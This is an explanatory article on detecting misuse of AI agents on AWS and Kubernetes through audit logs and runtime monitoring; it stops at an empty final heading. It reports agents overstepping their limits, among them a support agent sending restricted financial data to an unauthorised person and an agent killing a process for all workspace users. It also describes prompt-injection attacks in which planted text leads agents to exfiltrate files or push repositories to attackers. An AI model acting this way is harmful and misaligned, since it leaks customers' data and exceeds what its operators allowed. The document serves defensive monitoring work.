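# Detecting Misuse of Cloud AI Workloads: Audit Logs and Container Runtime Monitoring

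## AI agents in cloud containers and the traces they leave

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell, a database query or a web request. Many companies run agents on rented cloud machines to answer support tickets, investigate outages or write and run code. An agent needs valid credentials for this work, which makes its misuse hard to spot. For example, an agent may pass customer data to the wrong person using only requests that the company allows.

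Security teams look for such misuse mainly in audit logs and runtime monitoring data. Audit logs record requests to the interfaces of a cloud provider or Kubernetes cluster. Runtime monitoring tracks processes, file access and network connections on the machine while the workload runs. What either can reveal depends a good deal on how the agent works and whose credentials it uses.

### How an agent runs in the cloud

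*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into three parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that carries prompts, tool calls and results between them. The model only produces text. When this text includes a tool call, such as a request to open a file, ordinary code outside the model carries it out.

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop that runs Codex, the company's coding agent. The loop adds each tool's output to the model's input and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops making tool calls and ends the turn with a message to the user. A coding agent's main product is usually the code it changed on the machine, so someone who reads only the closing message can miss most of the activity.

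Three properties of this loop matter for security, according to Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a proposed security design for agents on Kubernetes:

- Whatever a tool returns goes back into the model's context, the text from which the model works out its next step. A ticket or a log line can therefore influence what the agent does next.
- The agent picks its tools and their arguments while it runs. Nobody can read its behaviour off its code beforehand. Told to find and fix a bug in a login module, to take an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent might open files, start a compiler and run tests, in an order that no programmer wrote down.
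- Many agents keep a memory between sessions, so a single planted instruction can go on working long after the agent first read it.

The loop usually runs in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs. A container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel with the other containers there. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, manages them in units called pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* explains that a pod holds one or more containers (most often one) that share storage and a single network address. Pods are disposable. If a machine fails, Kubernetes can start a replacement pod on another one, and it runs several copies at once to handle more work. A single support agent may therefore run as five identical pods, and a pod that behaved oddly may no longer exist by the time an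 investigator looks for it.

The model often runs outside the agent's container. Podala Narasimha treats the model provider as a service that the agent reaches over the network, outside the cluster's zone of trust. Tool results go back into the model's context, so an agent with a hosted model sends the customer records it reads to the provider as a normal part of its work. Because data routinely leaves the container for legitimate reasons, exfiltration has to be defined more narrowly, as moving data to a person or place that is not entitled to it.

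To read a file in cloud storage, a program needs credentials, and a container obtains them through its workload identity, the role or service account under which it makes its requests. EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, has a feature for this called Pod Identity. An administrator associates a role (a named set of AWS permissions) with a service account (an identity inside Kubernetes), and adds the Pod Identity service to the role's trust policy, which AWS requires before pods can use the role. The rest happens automatically, in the sequence that AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* sets out:

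1. When a pod with that service account starts, the cluster puts a token in a file inside the pod, together with settings that tell programs where to ask for credentials. The token in AWS's example lasts 24 hours.
2. A helper program on the machine fetches temporary credentials for the role. AWS calls this helper the "Pod Identity Agent", though it has nothing to do with AI agents.
3. Programs in the container that use AWS's software libraries find the helper through those settings, collect the credentials and use them for their requests.

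The identity used in this sequence belongs to the pod, and neither the language model nor the person who asked the agent for help is involved. A script that the agent writes and runs in the same container can usually get the same credentials as the agent's own code, and the storage service will accept them from either.

Some designs keep credentials away from the agent. Podala Narasimha proposes giving them to separate tool servers behind a gateway that checks every tool call, and running generated code in a container with no credentials. Requests to the storage service would then come from the tool server's identity. His paper reports no measurements of how well this works. The example further down uses the simpler arrangement, with the credentials in the agent's own container.

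### Control plane and data plane

Cloud providers separate managing a service from using it. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines the control plane as the interfaces through which customers create, describe, change, delete and list resources, and the data plane as the part that does the service's main job. Creating a storage bucket is a control-plane action, while getting a file out of it is a data-plane action. An agent that reads customer records all day works almost entirely on the data plane, though the engineer who set up its bucket and its role worked on the control plane. Kubernetes has its own control plane, centred on the API server, which receives requests to create or change pods.

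CloudTrail, the audit log on AWS, follows the same division. Management events record control-plane operations (AWS, *Logging management events*), and data events record data-plane operations, such as reading an object from Amazon S3, AWS's storage service (AWS, *Logging data events*). Trails log management events by default, but they log data events only if the customer enables them, at extra charge.

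People in the industry use "control-plane logs" to mean audit logs in general, including records of data access. In *AI Workload Security on AWS*, Ben Naim (2026), a vice president at the runtime monitoring vendor ARMO, writes that CloudTrail records calls "at the control plane". But in one of his scenarios CloudTrail records someone writing objects to a storage bucket, which AWS classes as data events. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists "control-plane detectors" for AI agents, several of which analyse data access logs to look for data leaving BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

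A reader who takes "control-plane logs" literally will assume that reads of customer data never appear in them, while one who has seen such reads in one company's logs may assume that every company logs them. "Audit log" is the safer term because it implies neither.

AWS's definition of the data plane also includes the running virtual machine. The audit log does not record a program starting inside that machine, because starting a program does not in itself make a request to an AWS interface.

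### Who or what causes the misuse

The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which an outsider steers the agent through text that it reads. A language model does not reliably separate instructions from data, so a sentence in a web page, a ticket or a tool's description can work as a command, which the agent then carries out with its own credentials. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack on a coding agent that they had told to download and build a software project. The project's README file sent the agent to a web page with hidden text. That text led the agent to read a system file listing the machine's user accounts and send it to a collection server, using a command disguised as a build step. In a vendor's hypothetical example, Ben Naim describes a support agent that reads a doctored ticket, then makes the same calls as before with altered parameters and exports 50,000 customer records.

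An authorised user can also direct the agent to do harm. Snowflake, a data-platform company that is building a detector for dangerous agent activity, gives the example of an insider who has an agent bypass required approvals and transfer sensitive files to an unauthorised destination. Such a user may spread the job over many requests that each look harmless. Podala Narasimha describes how a user with few permissions can get the agent to fetch what the user could not fetch alone. This works when the agent acts under its own broad service account and nobody checks the request against the user's rights. But a dishonest user may be entitled to see every record the agent reads, and do wrong only by sending the records somewhere unauthorised.

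Sometimes an agent exceeds its task unprompted, without anyone intending harm. In Snowflake's example, an agent resolving a support request retrieves restricted financial data and includes it in a reply to someone not authorized to see it. Podala Narasimha calls harm without an adversary "benign failure" and attributes it to model errors, hallucination or feedback loops. Snowflake also reports observing one case internally, in a trial on about 12,000 records of agent activity by its engineering staff. Analysts confirmed one instance of what the company calls rogue-agent activity, in which an agent terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. No data leaked, according to Snowflake, which is the only source for the incident.

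These causes can produce identical actions. For example, a reply to one customer might contain another customer's account details because of a sentence planted in a document, a dishonest employee, or a bad guess by the model. To identify the cause, an investigator needs to know what text went into the model and what the user asked for. The company's response should depend on the cause, since dismissing an employee would not remove a poisoned document.

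### An example in three versions

A customer-support agent might run in a Kubernetes pod on AWS and read an average of 4,000 customer records a day from a storage bucket, under a role that allows it to read all of them. Each record is a separate file, so reading one takes one request. If 300 records leaked, that would be 7.5% of the number it reads on an average day.

- Case 1: The agent reads 300 records that it may read and places them in an ordinary output, such as a reply or a file in an approved repository. It uses only the tools that it uses every day. This is a leak because the person who receives the reply, or the people who can open the repository, have no right to the records.
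- Case 2: The agent reads the 300 records and then starts a new program in its container, which sends them to an unfamiliar host, one that the agent has no history of contacting.
- Case 3: Someone takes the agent's credentials and uses them from elsewhere to read the same bucket. Temporary AWS credentials are strings of characters, and unless a policy restricts where they work, a copy is good on any machine until it expires. The agent's own program takes no part in the reading.

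Snowflake's support agent, which included financial data in a reply, is an example of case 1. The attack staged by Zheng and colleagues resembles case 2, as does another of Ben Naim's scenarios, in which a tool call runs the data-transfer program curl to send the contents of the agent's context to an outside address.

An outsider, a user or the agent's own overreach could cause case 1 or case 2. Case 3 requires a person, or a program working for one, to obtain and use the credentials. The agent may still have exposed them by accident, for instance by writing them to a log that too many people can read.

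### Where a trace could be

There are four places in which any of these leaks might leave a trace.

- The audit log holds requests to the cloud's and the cluster's interfaces, with CloudTrail covering AWS and the API server's own log covering Kubernetes.
- A network log holds the addresses that exchanged traffic and the amount of it; ARMO counts AWS's version, VPC Flow Logs, among the building blocks for watching an agent on EKS.
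- Runtime events come from a sensor on the machine or in the container, such as Falco or Tetragon, two tools that, according to *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions security controls check, record process activity across the whole kernel by means of eBPF, a Linux facility for running small verified programs there.
- The agent trace is the ordered record of the agent's prompts, model responses, tool calls and results, which AWS collects automatically for agents on its AgentCore Runtime platform and treats as separate from CloudTrail's record of their requests.

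In each of these places, a leak is either unrecorded (no event exists), ordinary (an event exists but resembles legitimate work), or distinguishable (an event sets the leak apart). The same leak can be unrecorded in one place and distinguishable in another. Changing the settings can also change the result. For example, when a company turns on data events in CloudTrail, reads of its bucket begin to appear.

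"Distinguishable" here means only that the evidence exists, even if nobody reads it for a month. What counts as "ordinary" depends on the workload. Google Cloud has a detector that reports when a compiler starts inside an agent's container, because attackers sometimes build their tools there. That would be strange for an agent that answers support tickets, but the bug-fixing agent that Zheng and colleagues describe might start a compiler many times in a morning.

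## What cloud and Kubernetes audit logs record

When the support agent in the example reads a customer's record, it sends S3 a request for one file. CloudTrail records the request if the company has turned on data events for the bucket that holds the file. Kubernetes keeps a separate audit log of requests to its own API, so the S3 request does not appear in it. The evidence available to an investigator therefore depends on which API the agent used and how the company set up the log.

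### A CloudTrail record, field by field

The table shows the main parts of such a record, with fictional values. The field names come from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

| Part | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Time | eventTime | 2026-10-05, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Caller | userIdentity (type) | AssumedRole |
| Caller and session | userIdentity (arn) | assumed-role/SupportAgentRole/session-0417 |
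| Start of session | creationDate | 2026-10-05, 08:50:03 UTC |
| Action | eventName | GetObject |
| Resource | requestParameters | bucket customer-records, file customer-20817.json |
| Source address | sourceIPAddress | 10.0.12.34 |
| Client program | userAgent | Boto3/1.34.0 Python/3.11.0 |
| Result | errorCode | (absent) |
| Result | responseElements | null |
| Class of event | eventCategory | Data |

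The caller here is a role. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, the type "AssumedRole" marks a request that used temporary credentials obtained through a role. All five pods of the support agent use SupportAgentRole, as does any script the agent writes and runs in its container, so an investigator cannot tell from the role's name alone which pod or script made the request.

CloudTrail has a field, sourceIdentity, for the person behind a role. An administrator can require users to state their identity when they assume a role, and that identity then appears in the events that follow. This works well for employees who switch roles by hand, but in the example the pod assumes the role, and the customer who wrote the support ticket has no AWS identity to state.

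The last part of the caller's name, session-0417, is the session name, a label attached to the temporary credentials. The creation date is when AWS issued them. An investigator can use these two values to group the requests made with one set of credentials, but may need other records to match the group to a particular pod.

GetObject is the S3 operation that reads a file, and its request parameters identify the file. Because the support agent reads one file per request, an investigator could use the log to list every customer whose record the agent read on a given day. An agent that queries a database is harder to track because one query can return thousands of customers, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the amount of data.

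The source address is where the request came from. If someone uses the agent's credentials on another machine (case 3), the role and session would stay the same, but the address would normally change. The client program is a weaker clue because the client sends its own description, so an attacker's script can send the same text as Boto3, AWS's library for Python.

CloudTrail includes an error code only if the request failed, for example because the caller lacked permission, so its absence here means the read succeeded. The response elements field covers actions that create, change or delete something, and is always null for reads. The record therefore identifies the customer's file but holds none of its contents. It also has no field for why the agent wanted the file or what the agent did with it afterwards.

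The timestamp in an AWS audit log entry marks when the request was completed. It comes from the AWS machine that served the request, so a program that changes the clock in its own container can't alter the timestamp.

Customers who use CloudTrail Lake, an AWS feature for storing and querying events, can add context to these records, such as a tag that marks a bucket as confidential. AWS does not include this context in the files it delivers to an ordinary trail. It closed Lake to new customers on 31 May 2026, so a company that did not use it before then has to look up such tags separately.

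### Which events AWS records by default

CloudTrail records four categories of events: management, data, network activity and Insights. Insights events report unusual rates of requests or errors. By default, CloudTrail logs only management events.

Management events record changes such as creating part of a network or attaching a policy to a role, which can give an agent new permissions. According to AWS, they also include some events that are not API requests, such as a person signing in to the AWS console. Changes to the logging itself are management events too. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* includes a sample record of a user starting logging on a trail.

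Every AWS account has an Event history, which AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes as a searchable record of the past 90 days of management events in one AWS region. Customers cannot edit it, and viewing it costs nothing. To keep events longer, a company creates a trail, which delivers log files to a storage bucket, typically about five minutes after each logged request.

AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* explains that data events never appear in the Event history. Someone who checks the history after a suspected leak will find no reads of the customer bucket, even if the agent read thousands of files that day. The trail will contain those reads only if someone turned on data events before the leak, since turning them on later does not recover earlier requests.

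Data events cost extra, and AWS warns that they are often numerous. The support agent alone would generate about 4,000 a day, or 1.46 million a year. Customers can reduce the volume with selectors, which filter events by properties such as the name of the action or the resource. A company that has "turned on data events" may therefore be logging only one bucket out of twenty, or only writes. To record the example leak, it would have to log reads of the customer bucket.

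Network activity events record requests to AWS services that pass through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between a company's own network on AWS and an AWS service. Despite their name, they do not record network traffic in general. AWS made them generally available in February 2025 (AWS, 2025). The endpoint's owner can log every request through it, or only the requests that the endpoint's policy refused. These events are off by default and cost extra. According to AWS's *Logging network activity events*, customers must configure them separately for each AWS service they want to cover.

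Suppose a program in the agent's pod uses an outsider's AWS credentials to upload customer records to the outsider's bucket. The company's data events would not normally cover the upload, because neither the caller nor the bucket belongs to the company. But a network activity event can record it if the request goes through the company's endpoint. An upload to an ordinary website, as in case 2, produces no network activity event because it is not a request to AWS.

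### Calls to hosted models and agents

Many agents on AWS use a model from Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. CloudTrail records calls to Bedrock and classifies them by operation and by endpoint (the address to which the program sends its calls). The table draws on AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* and *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, and on AWS's documentation for AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to their tools.

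| Call | Class | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| InvokeModel or Converse, on the bedrock-runtime endpoint | Management | Yes |
| CreateInference, on the bedrock-mantle endpoint | Data | No |
| InvokeAgent or InvokeInlineAgent, which call an agent hosted by Bedrock | Data | No |
| Requests to AgentCore Gateway | Data | No |

The first row is a little surprising because sending 300 customers' files to a model in a prompt can be a management event, which is logged by default, while reading one customer's file from S3 is a data event, which is not. A company that moves its agent from bedrock-runtime to bedrock-mantle loses its record of model calls unless it turns on data events for the new endpoint. Even then, saved searches that filter on the old service name will miss these calls, because bedrock-mantle events carry a different one.

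The CloudTrail record does not contain the prompt in any of these cases. In AWS's sample record of an InvokeModel call, the only request parameter is the name of the model, and the response field is null. An investigator would learn that SupportAgentRole called a certain model at 09:14, but not what it sent.

Two other kinds of event reveal more about the content of a call. When a program asks for the model's answer as a stream, AWS logs an extra event after the answer ends, with the number of input and output tokens (the units of text a model processes, often parts of words). AWS's sample has 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens. A sudden jump in input tokens could mean that the agent put far more data than usual into its prompt, or just that a customer attached a long document. The extra event has the same name and caller as the first, so anyone who counts both will count each streamed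 call twice.

The other kind comes from guardrails, which are filters that check text going into or out of a model. If a company turns on data events for guardrails, the events include the filter's result. In a sample dated August 2026, two guardrails checked the same input and, between them, detected and blocked violent content and an email address. These events could help a company that has a guardrail to look for customer data, but they still leave out the text that set off the filter.

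To keep the text of prompts and responses, a company needs model invocation logging, which is separate from CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, it can collect the full request and response for each supported call, along with the role and session that made the call. It is off by default, and it covers the bedrock-runtime endpoint but currently does not cover bedrock-mantle. A company would have to record prompts sent to bedrock-mantle another way, such as in the agent's own code.

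When an agent uses tools, the results go back into the model's input, so this log's entry for one model call can contain records the agent read a moment earlier. The model's response can contain the next tool call. An investigator might therefore see a planted instruction in a ticket, followed by the model's request to send data somewhere. The log may not show whether the agent's code carried out that request, because the result appears only if a later prompt includes it.

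The log will also hold customer data, which the company then has to protect. Size can be a problem too. AWS puts requests and responses of up to 100 KB directly in the log entry and stores larger ones as separate files in S3. A prompt with 300 customer records of 1 KB each would be three times the limit. A company that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and sets up no S3 location for large items could end up without the text of the prompts that matter most in a leak.

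Neither CloudTrail nor Bedrock's invocation log records an agent's calls to a model provider outside AWS, because those calls are ordinary internet connections.

### Defaults on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure have long divided their logs in similar ways, under different names. Defaults can change, so a company should confirm them in its own account.

| Provider | Changes to resources | Reads of stored data |
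|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events: on | Data events: off |
| Google Cloud | Admin Activity logs: on, and customers cannot turn them off | Data Access logs: off, except for BigQuery |
| Azure | Activity log: on | Resource logs: off until the customer creates a diagnostic setting |

The division affects detection as well as later investigation. Google Cloud has a detector for AI agents that export a live database to a publicly accessible storage bucket. The detector is on by default, but it relies on the database's data access logs. If the company has not turned those on, the detector cannot detect an export, so a lack of alerts does not mean that none took place.

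### How Kubernetes records a request

The Kubernetes audit log records requests to the cluster's API server. A person or program sends the server a request to create a pod, for example, or to read a secret (an object that stores sensitive data such as a password). The server identifies the sender, checks their permissions, and applies any other rules the cluster has for such objects. Then it carries out the request and responds.

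Kubernetes' *Auditing*, in the edition for version 1.36, defines four stages at which the server can generate an audit event for a request:

- RequestReceived: the audit component has the request but has not yet passed it on for processing.
- ResponseStarted: the server has sent the headers of its response but not the body. This stage exists only for long-running requests, such as a program that watches a set of pods for changes.
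- ResponseComplete: the server has finished sending the response.
- Panic: the server hit an internal failure while handling the request.

One request can therefore produce more than one event, and a count of events can overstate the number of requests.

An audit policy then determines how much of each event, if any, is kept. The policy is a list of rules, each assigning one of four levels. The table shows what each level would keep if the support agent asked the API server for a secret that held a database password.

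| Level | What it keeps | For the agent's read of the secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No event |
| Metadata | The user, time, action and object, without the bodies of the request or response | Which account read which secret, and when |
| Request | Metadata and the body of the request | The same, since a read has no body to keep |
| RequestResponse | Metadata and the bodies of both | The password as well, in an encoding that anyone can reverse |

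More detailed logging is not always better, because logs at the highest level can contain passwords that an attacker could steal. The sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation logs access to secrets at the Metadata level, which is enough to show who read them.

Kubernetes applies only the first rule that matches a request, so the order of the rules matters. For example, an administrator who finds the support agent's requests too noisy might put a rule at the top that assigns None to its service account. A later rule that records every access to secrets would then have no effect on the agent, even though that rule looks correct on its own. If no rule matches a request, the level is None, and if the API server has no policy file, the cluster logs no audit events.

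On a managed service, the provider controls much of this. Google Cloud's *Audit policy* describes the same stages and levels for GKE, Google's managed Kubernetes service.

A Kubernetes audit event resembles a CloudTrail record. *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, last updated in April 2026, lists its fields, among them the authenticated user, the action (which Kubernetes calls the verb), the object, the source addresses and the response status. It warns against trusting the name of the client program, which the client itself supplies, or any source address except the last, because the client can forge the others. The user's identity is more reliable because the server has checked it, although a stolen token passes the same check.

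### Commands run inside a pod

An engineer who wants to look around inside a running pod can open a shell there with the command "kubectl exec" (kubectl is the standard command-line client for Kubernetes). This goes through the API server, so the server can log it. For a pod called support-agent-1, the address in the request might look like this:

`/api/v1/namespaces/support/pods/support-agent-1/exec?command=sh&stdin=true&tty=true`

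The address contains the command to run, here "sh", which starts a shell. The last two settings make the session interactive. Even at the Metadata level, the audit event includes this address, the engineer's identity and the time.

Suppose the engineer then types a command that prints a file of customer records to the screen. The API server relays the keystrokes and the output, but audit entries have no field for either. The log entry is the same whether the engineer looked at a configuration setting or copied out every record in the container.

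The audit log records the whole command if it is in the original request. Someone who uses kubectl exec to run "cat /data/export.csv" directly, without opening a shell first, leaves both the program's name and the file's path in the request's address. Elastic's *How to correlate Kubernetes audit logs with container runtime data* describes an attack that the company, which sells security monitoring software, staged on its own EKS cluster. Its researchers used exec to run nsenter and chroot, two programs that can help an attacker get out of a container and onto the host machine, and had each start a harmless program called "true". Elastic's runtime sensor recorded only "true", because nsenter and chroot hand their process over to the program they start. The audit log had the complete command, including nsenter and chroot.

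But an AI agent rarely needs exec to run a command in its own container. If it has a shell tool, the agent's code starts the program directly and sends nothing to the API server. In case 2, the agent starts a new program to send out the 300 records. The Kubernetes audit log has no event for this, even if its policy logs everything at the highest level.

### Traffic that bypasses the Kubernetes API

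The agent's network traffic does not go through the API server either. The API server helps to set up the pod, but the pod makes its own connections when it queries a database, fetches a file from S3 or opens a website.

The Kubernetes log does not record the reads in any of the three cases, or the upload in case 2. These events should not be classed as ordinary, because ordinary events are recorded and an investigator can count and compare them. With data events on, for example, CloudTrail might record 4,300 reads on a day when the agent usually makes about 4,000. The Kubernetes log contains none of these reads, so it would look the same whether or not the leak took place. A report that "the Kubernetes logs showed no unusual access to customer data" can therefore be true and still have no value as evidence.

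Some agents act through the API server. For example, an agent that investigates outages may list pods, read their logs and restart them, and the server can record each of these requests. The audit log is much more informative about this agent than about the one that answers support tickets, even though both may run on the same cluster.

### What audit logs do best

The service that receives a request writes the audit record, outside the workload that sent the request. A program that has taken over the support agent's container can stop the agent's own logging or fill it with false entries, but if data events are on, it cannot read a file from S3 without CloudTrail recording the read. To delete that record, the program would need access to the company's log storage, which the agent's role should not have.

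Audit logs also record requests from callers the company does not know about. In case 3, the agent's container takes no part in the leak, so a sensor inside it would not record the leak. But whoever uses the stolen credentials still has to send requests to S3, and the same log records their reads and the agent's, whichever machine they come from.

The logs are most useful when an attacker has to change something or obtain more access. In Elastic's staged attack, a service account that belonged to an ordinary workload did the following, all of which the Kubernetes audit log recorded:

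1. It explored the cluster, and the server refused some of its requests.
2. It read secrets.
3. It requested a new token for a service account.
4. It created a pod with unusual powers, including access to the processes and the entire file system of the host machine.
5. It ran commands in that pod through exec.

A support agent has no reason to do most of these things. A new pod with access to the host's files would look suspicious even if the company didn't know in detail how the agent usually behaves, but the company could learn very little from one more read of a customer record alone.

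How much of this a company would see depends on its audit policy. The settings that made the new pod dangerous were in the body of the request, which Kubernetes records only at the Request level and above. At the Metadata level, Elastic's researchers would have seen that the account created a pod, but not those settings. Elastic first noticed the account because its requests came from curl and a Python library instead of the usual client programs, but it warns that an attacker can easily fake the client name. The test is good evidence of what the log can contain, but Elastic sells the tools it used and knew what it was looking for, so the test tells us little about how often a security team would notice such an attack.

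On AWS, the equivalent steps, such as attaching a more powerful policy to the agent's role, are management events, so the Event history includes them without any setup. Kubernetes audit logs are less certain to record reads of secrets. Clusters often give a pod a secret as a file when the pod starts, and a program that later opens this file sends no request to the API server. Reading the service account token that Kubernetes places in a pod doesn't send a request either. In Elastic's test, the runtime sensor recorded a program reading the token's file.

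## Why an authorised data leak can look like normal activity

Suppose CloudTrail records every read of the customer bucket, and the support agent puts 300 customers' records into a reply to someone who has no right to them (case 1). The log then holds 300 successful reads by SupportAgentRole, among the 4,000 or so that the agent makes on an average day. An analyst may report that the reads were authorised, normal or legitimate. These words mean different things, and only "authorised" and "normal" fit this leak.

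### Authorised, normal and legitimate

A request is authorised if the policy permits it, normal if it resembles past requests, and legitimate if it serves the task that someone gave the agent. Any of these can be missing while the other two are present:

| What the support agent does | Authorised | Normal | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record of the customer who wrote the ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes |
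| Reads 40,000 records in a day because an engineer asked it to check every postal address | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tries an everyday read just after an administrator removed the permission by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reads 300 records for a reply to the wrong person | Yes | Yes | No |

AWS checks authorisation on every request, and anyone with a few weeks of logs can make a fair guess at what is normal. But to judge whether a read was legitimate, an investigator has to know what the agent was working on, and the log has no field for that.

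"Authorised" is also ambiguous, because AWS checks whether the agent's role is allowed to read the file but not whether the person who later receives the contents is allowed to have them. In case 1, AWS authorises every request even though the disclosure is unauthorised.

An agent's permissions reveal little about how it normally uses them. Ben Naim (2026) points out in *How to Detect AI-Mediated Data Exfiltration in the Cloud* that developers tend to give agents more permissions than the agents use, to avoid breaking anything. An agent with access to a customer database has the same permission whether it reads three rows a day or 24,000 in a minute.

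### The argument

The case that an audit log cannot reveal such a leak has four premises:

1. The agent makes its requests under its own valid identity.
2. The log records the caller, the action and the object, but not the reason for the request or where the data goes next.
3. A detector that works from the log therefore needs a forbidden action or a departure from habit.
4. The leak contains neither.

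If all four are true, the log shows only normal activity. They are true of case 1 as described, largely because of how the company set up its agent. A different setup can make any of them false.

The argument also assumes a log that records the reads. In *AI-Aware Threat Detection for Cloud Workloads*, Ben Naim (2026) describes an agent that pulls personal data from a database table it has never used. He calls the Kubernetes control plane "completely blind" to this. One of his reasons is that the agent's permissions were broad enough to include the table. But the place to look for database queries is the database's own log. The Kubernetes log does not cover them, so it would not show this one even if the database had refused it.

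### Whose authority the agent uses

The problem with the agent's valid identity predates AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The computer's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, then let it overwrite the bills.

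The user could not have done this directly. According to Hardy, it happened because the compiler held both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file.

The support agent is in much the same position. A customer who writes a ticket cannot read the bucket, but the agent can, and text in the ticket can influence what it reads. The agent is easier to confuse than the compiler was, since the attacker can use ordinary sentences instead of finding a particular file name. Not every leak fits this pattern. An employee who may see all the records and has the agent send them to a competitor does not need the agent's authority to read them, and an agent can include the wrong customer's details by mistake without anyone misleading it.

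Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, references that identify an object and carry the permission to use it. A user who had no permission for the billing file would then have had nothing to hand to the compiler. A company can get part of the same benefit on AWS by giving the agent a separate identity for each task:

1. A trusted program outside the agent's container receives the ticket and looks up which customer wrote it.
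2. The program requests temporary credentials whose policy covers only that customer's file, and puts the ticket number in the session name.
3. The agent receives those credentials, and no others, for the duration of the ticket.

A request for another customer's file now fails, and the failure appears in the log. Labelling the sessions makes the log more useful even without the narrow policy. If the agent handles 1,000 tickets a day and reads four records for each, 300 extra reads on one ticket bring that session to 304, or 76 times the average. Under a single shared role, the same extra reads appear as a 7.5% increase in the day's total.

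This works only if the agent cannot bypass it. If the pod also keeps its old role, a script in the container can use that role instead. The trusted program must also set the label, because whoever assumes a role can normally choose the session name. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) list session names that intruders chose in a real attack, including "explore", "pwned" and "claude-session". Intruders trying to blend in could have chosen names that looked routine.

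Giving each user a separate identity can similarly stop users from getting records through the agent that they could not open directly, and it gives an investigator a name to start from. It offers much less protection against a user who is entitled to all the records.

### Reasons and destinations

A company can also add some of the information that the log lacks. AWS lets a program label temporary credentials with session tags, such as "ticket: 4417" or "purpose: refund". AWS logs the tags when it issues the credentials, and an investigator can then match later reads to that session.

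A tag records why the session was opened, which may not be why the agent read a particular file or record. If ticket 4417 contains a planted instruction, everything the agent does as a result still carries the tag for ticket 4417. But the investigator knows which ticket to read, and may find the instruction there.

To see where data goes, the company can route all outgoing traffic through a few points it controls, such as a proxy server or the VPC endpoints whose requests CloudTrail can record. In case 2, the proxy's log would show a connection to an unfamiliar host, which is good evidence, although it comes from a network log and not the audit log.

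Many leaks go to familiar places. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, warns in the September 2026 edition of *AI risk and resilience* that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a channel for an intruder. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test from the report, in which Mandiant's testers targeted an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories and software build pipelines. They convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository that they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the testers' account on GitHub, which was an approved domain.

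Every step used something the company allowed. The assistant had permission to read the code, copying repositories was presumably part of its job, and the traffic went to an approved domain. The push would have looked ordinary in a network log that recorded only domain names. A log with the repository's full address could have distinguished it, because the repository belonged to someone else.

The assistant read the code with the company's authority, which makes it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, but it pushed the code to GitHub with a token that the testers had given it. The testers would hold any record that GitHub made of the push in the receiving account, so the company would have to rely on its own record of the copying and on whatever its network equipment recorded.

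The test is strong evidence that a list of approved domains will not stop a leak like this. It is weaker evidence about detection, because a security team might have noticed an assistant copying many repositories in one session if that was unusual for it.

Even a complete record of destinations would leave some leaks looking ordinary. Ben Naim describes three ways in which data can leave by a familiar route:

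- The attacker is a normal user of the agent and gets the data in its answer, so the data goes exactly where answers always go.
- The agent sends an email. The network log shows a connection to the company's usual mail server, whoever the recipient is.
- The agent writes the data to a wiki or a search index that more people can read than should see the data. Nothing leaves the company's network at that point, and the wrong person may open the page weeks later.

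The company's mail system usually records the recipient's address, and the wiki may record who opened the page. But to recognise a leak, an investigator also needs to know what the message or page contained and whether the reader was entitled to see it. The investigator can't work that out from CloudTrail's record of the original read, particularly if the agent summarised 300 records in a few paragraphs.

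### Decoys and threat lists

A detector that works from the log can look for more than forbidden actions and departures from habit. For example, the company can plant decoys in the bucket, such as records of invented customers. The agent's role is allowed to read these records, so doing so breaks no policy. But invented customers don't write tickets, so no ticket gives the agent a reason to open their records. A single read of a decoy is therefore suspicious, even if the rest of the day's activity looks ordinary.

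Decoys work by making legitimacy visible in the log, at least for a few records. How well they work depends on how many there are and how the leak selects its records. Suppose the bucket holds 100,000 records and the leak takes 300 at random. If a share *d* of the records are decoys, the chance that the leak includes at least one is approximately 1 − (1 − *d*)^300:

- With 100 decoys (0.1% of the records), the chance is about 26%.
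- With 1,000 decoys (1%), it is about 95%.

A leak that isn't random could include many more or far fewer decoys than a random one. A planted instruction that asks for every customer of one bank would miss all the decoys unless the company had invented some customers at that bank. An instruction to export everything would include all of them.

Keeping decoys out of legitimate tasks also takes some work. The engineer who has the agent check every postal address would set off an alert for every decoy in the bucket. The company could filter decoys out of such jobs, but it would then have to keep a list of them, and anyone who obtained the list could avoid them.

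Another option is to check activity against outside knowledge of threats. GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, analyses CloudTrail events, among other data, and reports suspicious activity as "findings". AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes findings for requests from addresses on a threat list and for access keys that Amazon's threat intelligence has identified as potentially compromised. These can catch a thief who uses a known malicious server. They don't help in case 1, where the agent sends the requests from its own address with credentials that nobody stole.

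### Narrow permissions

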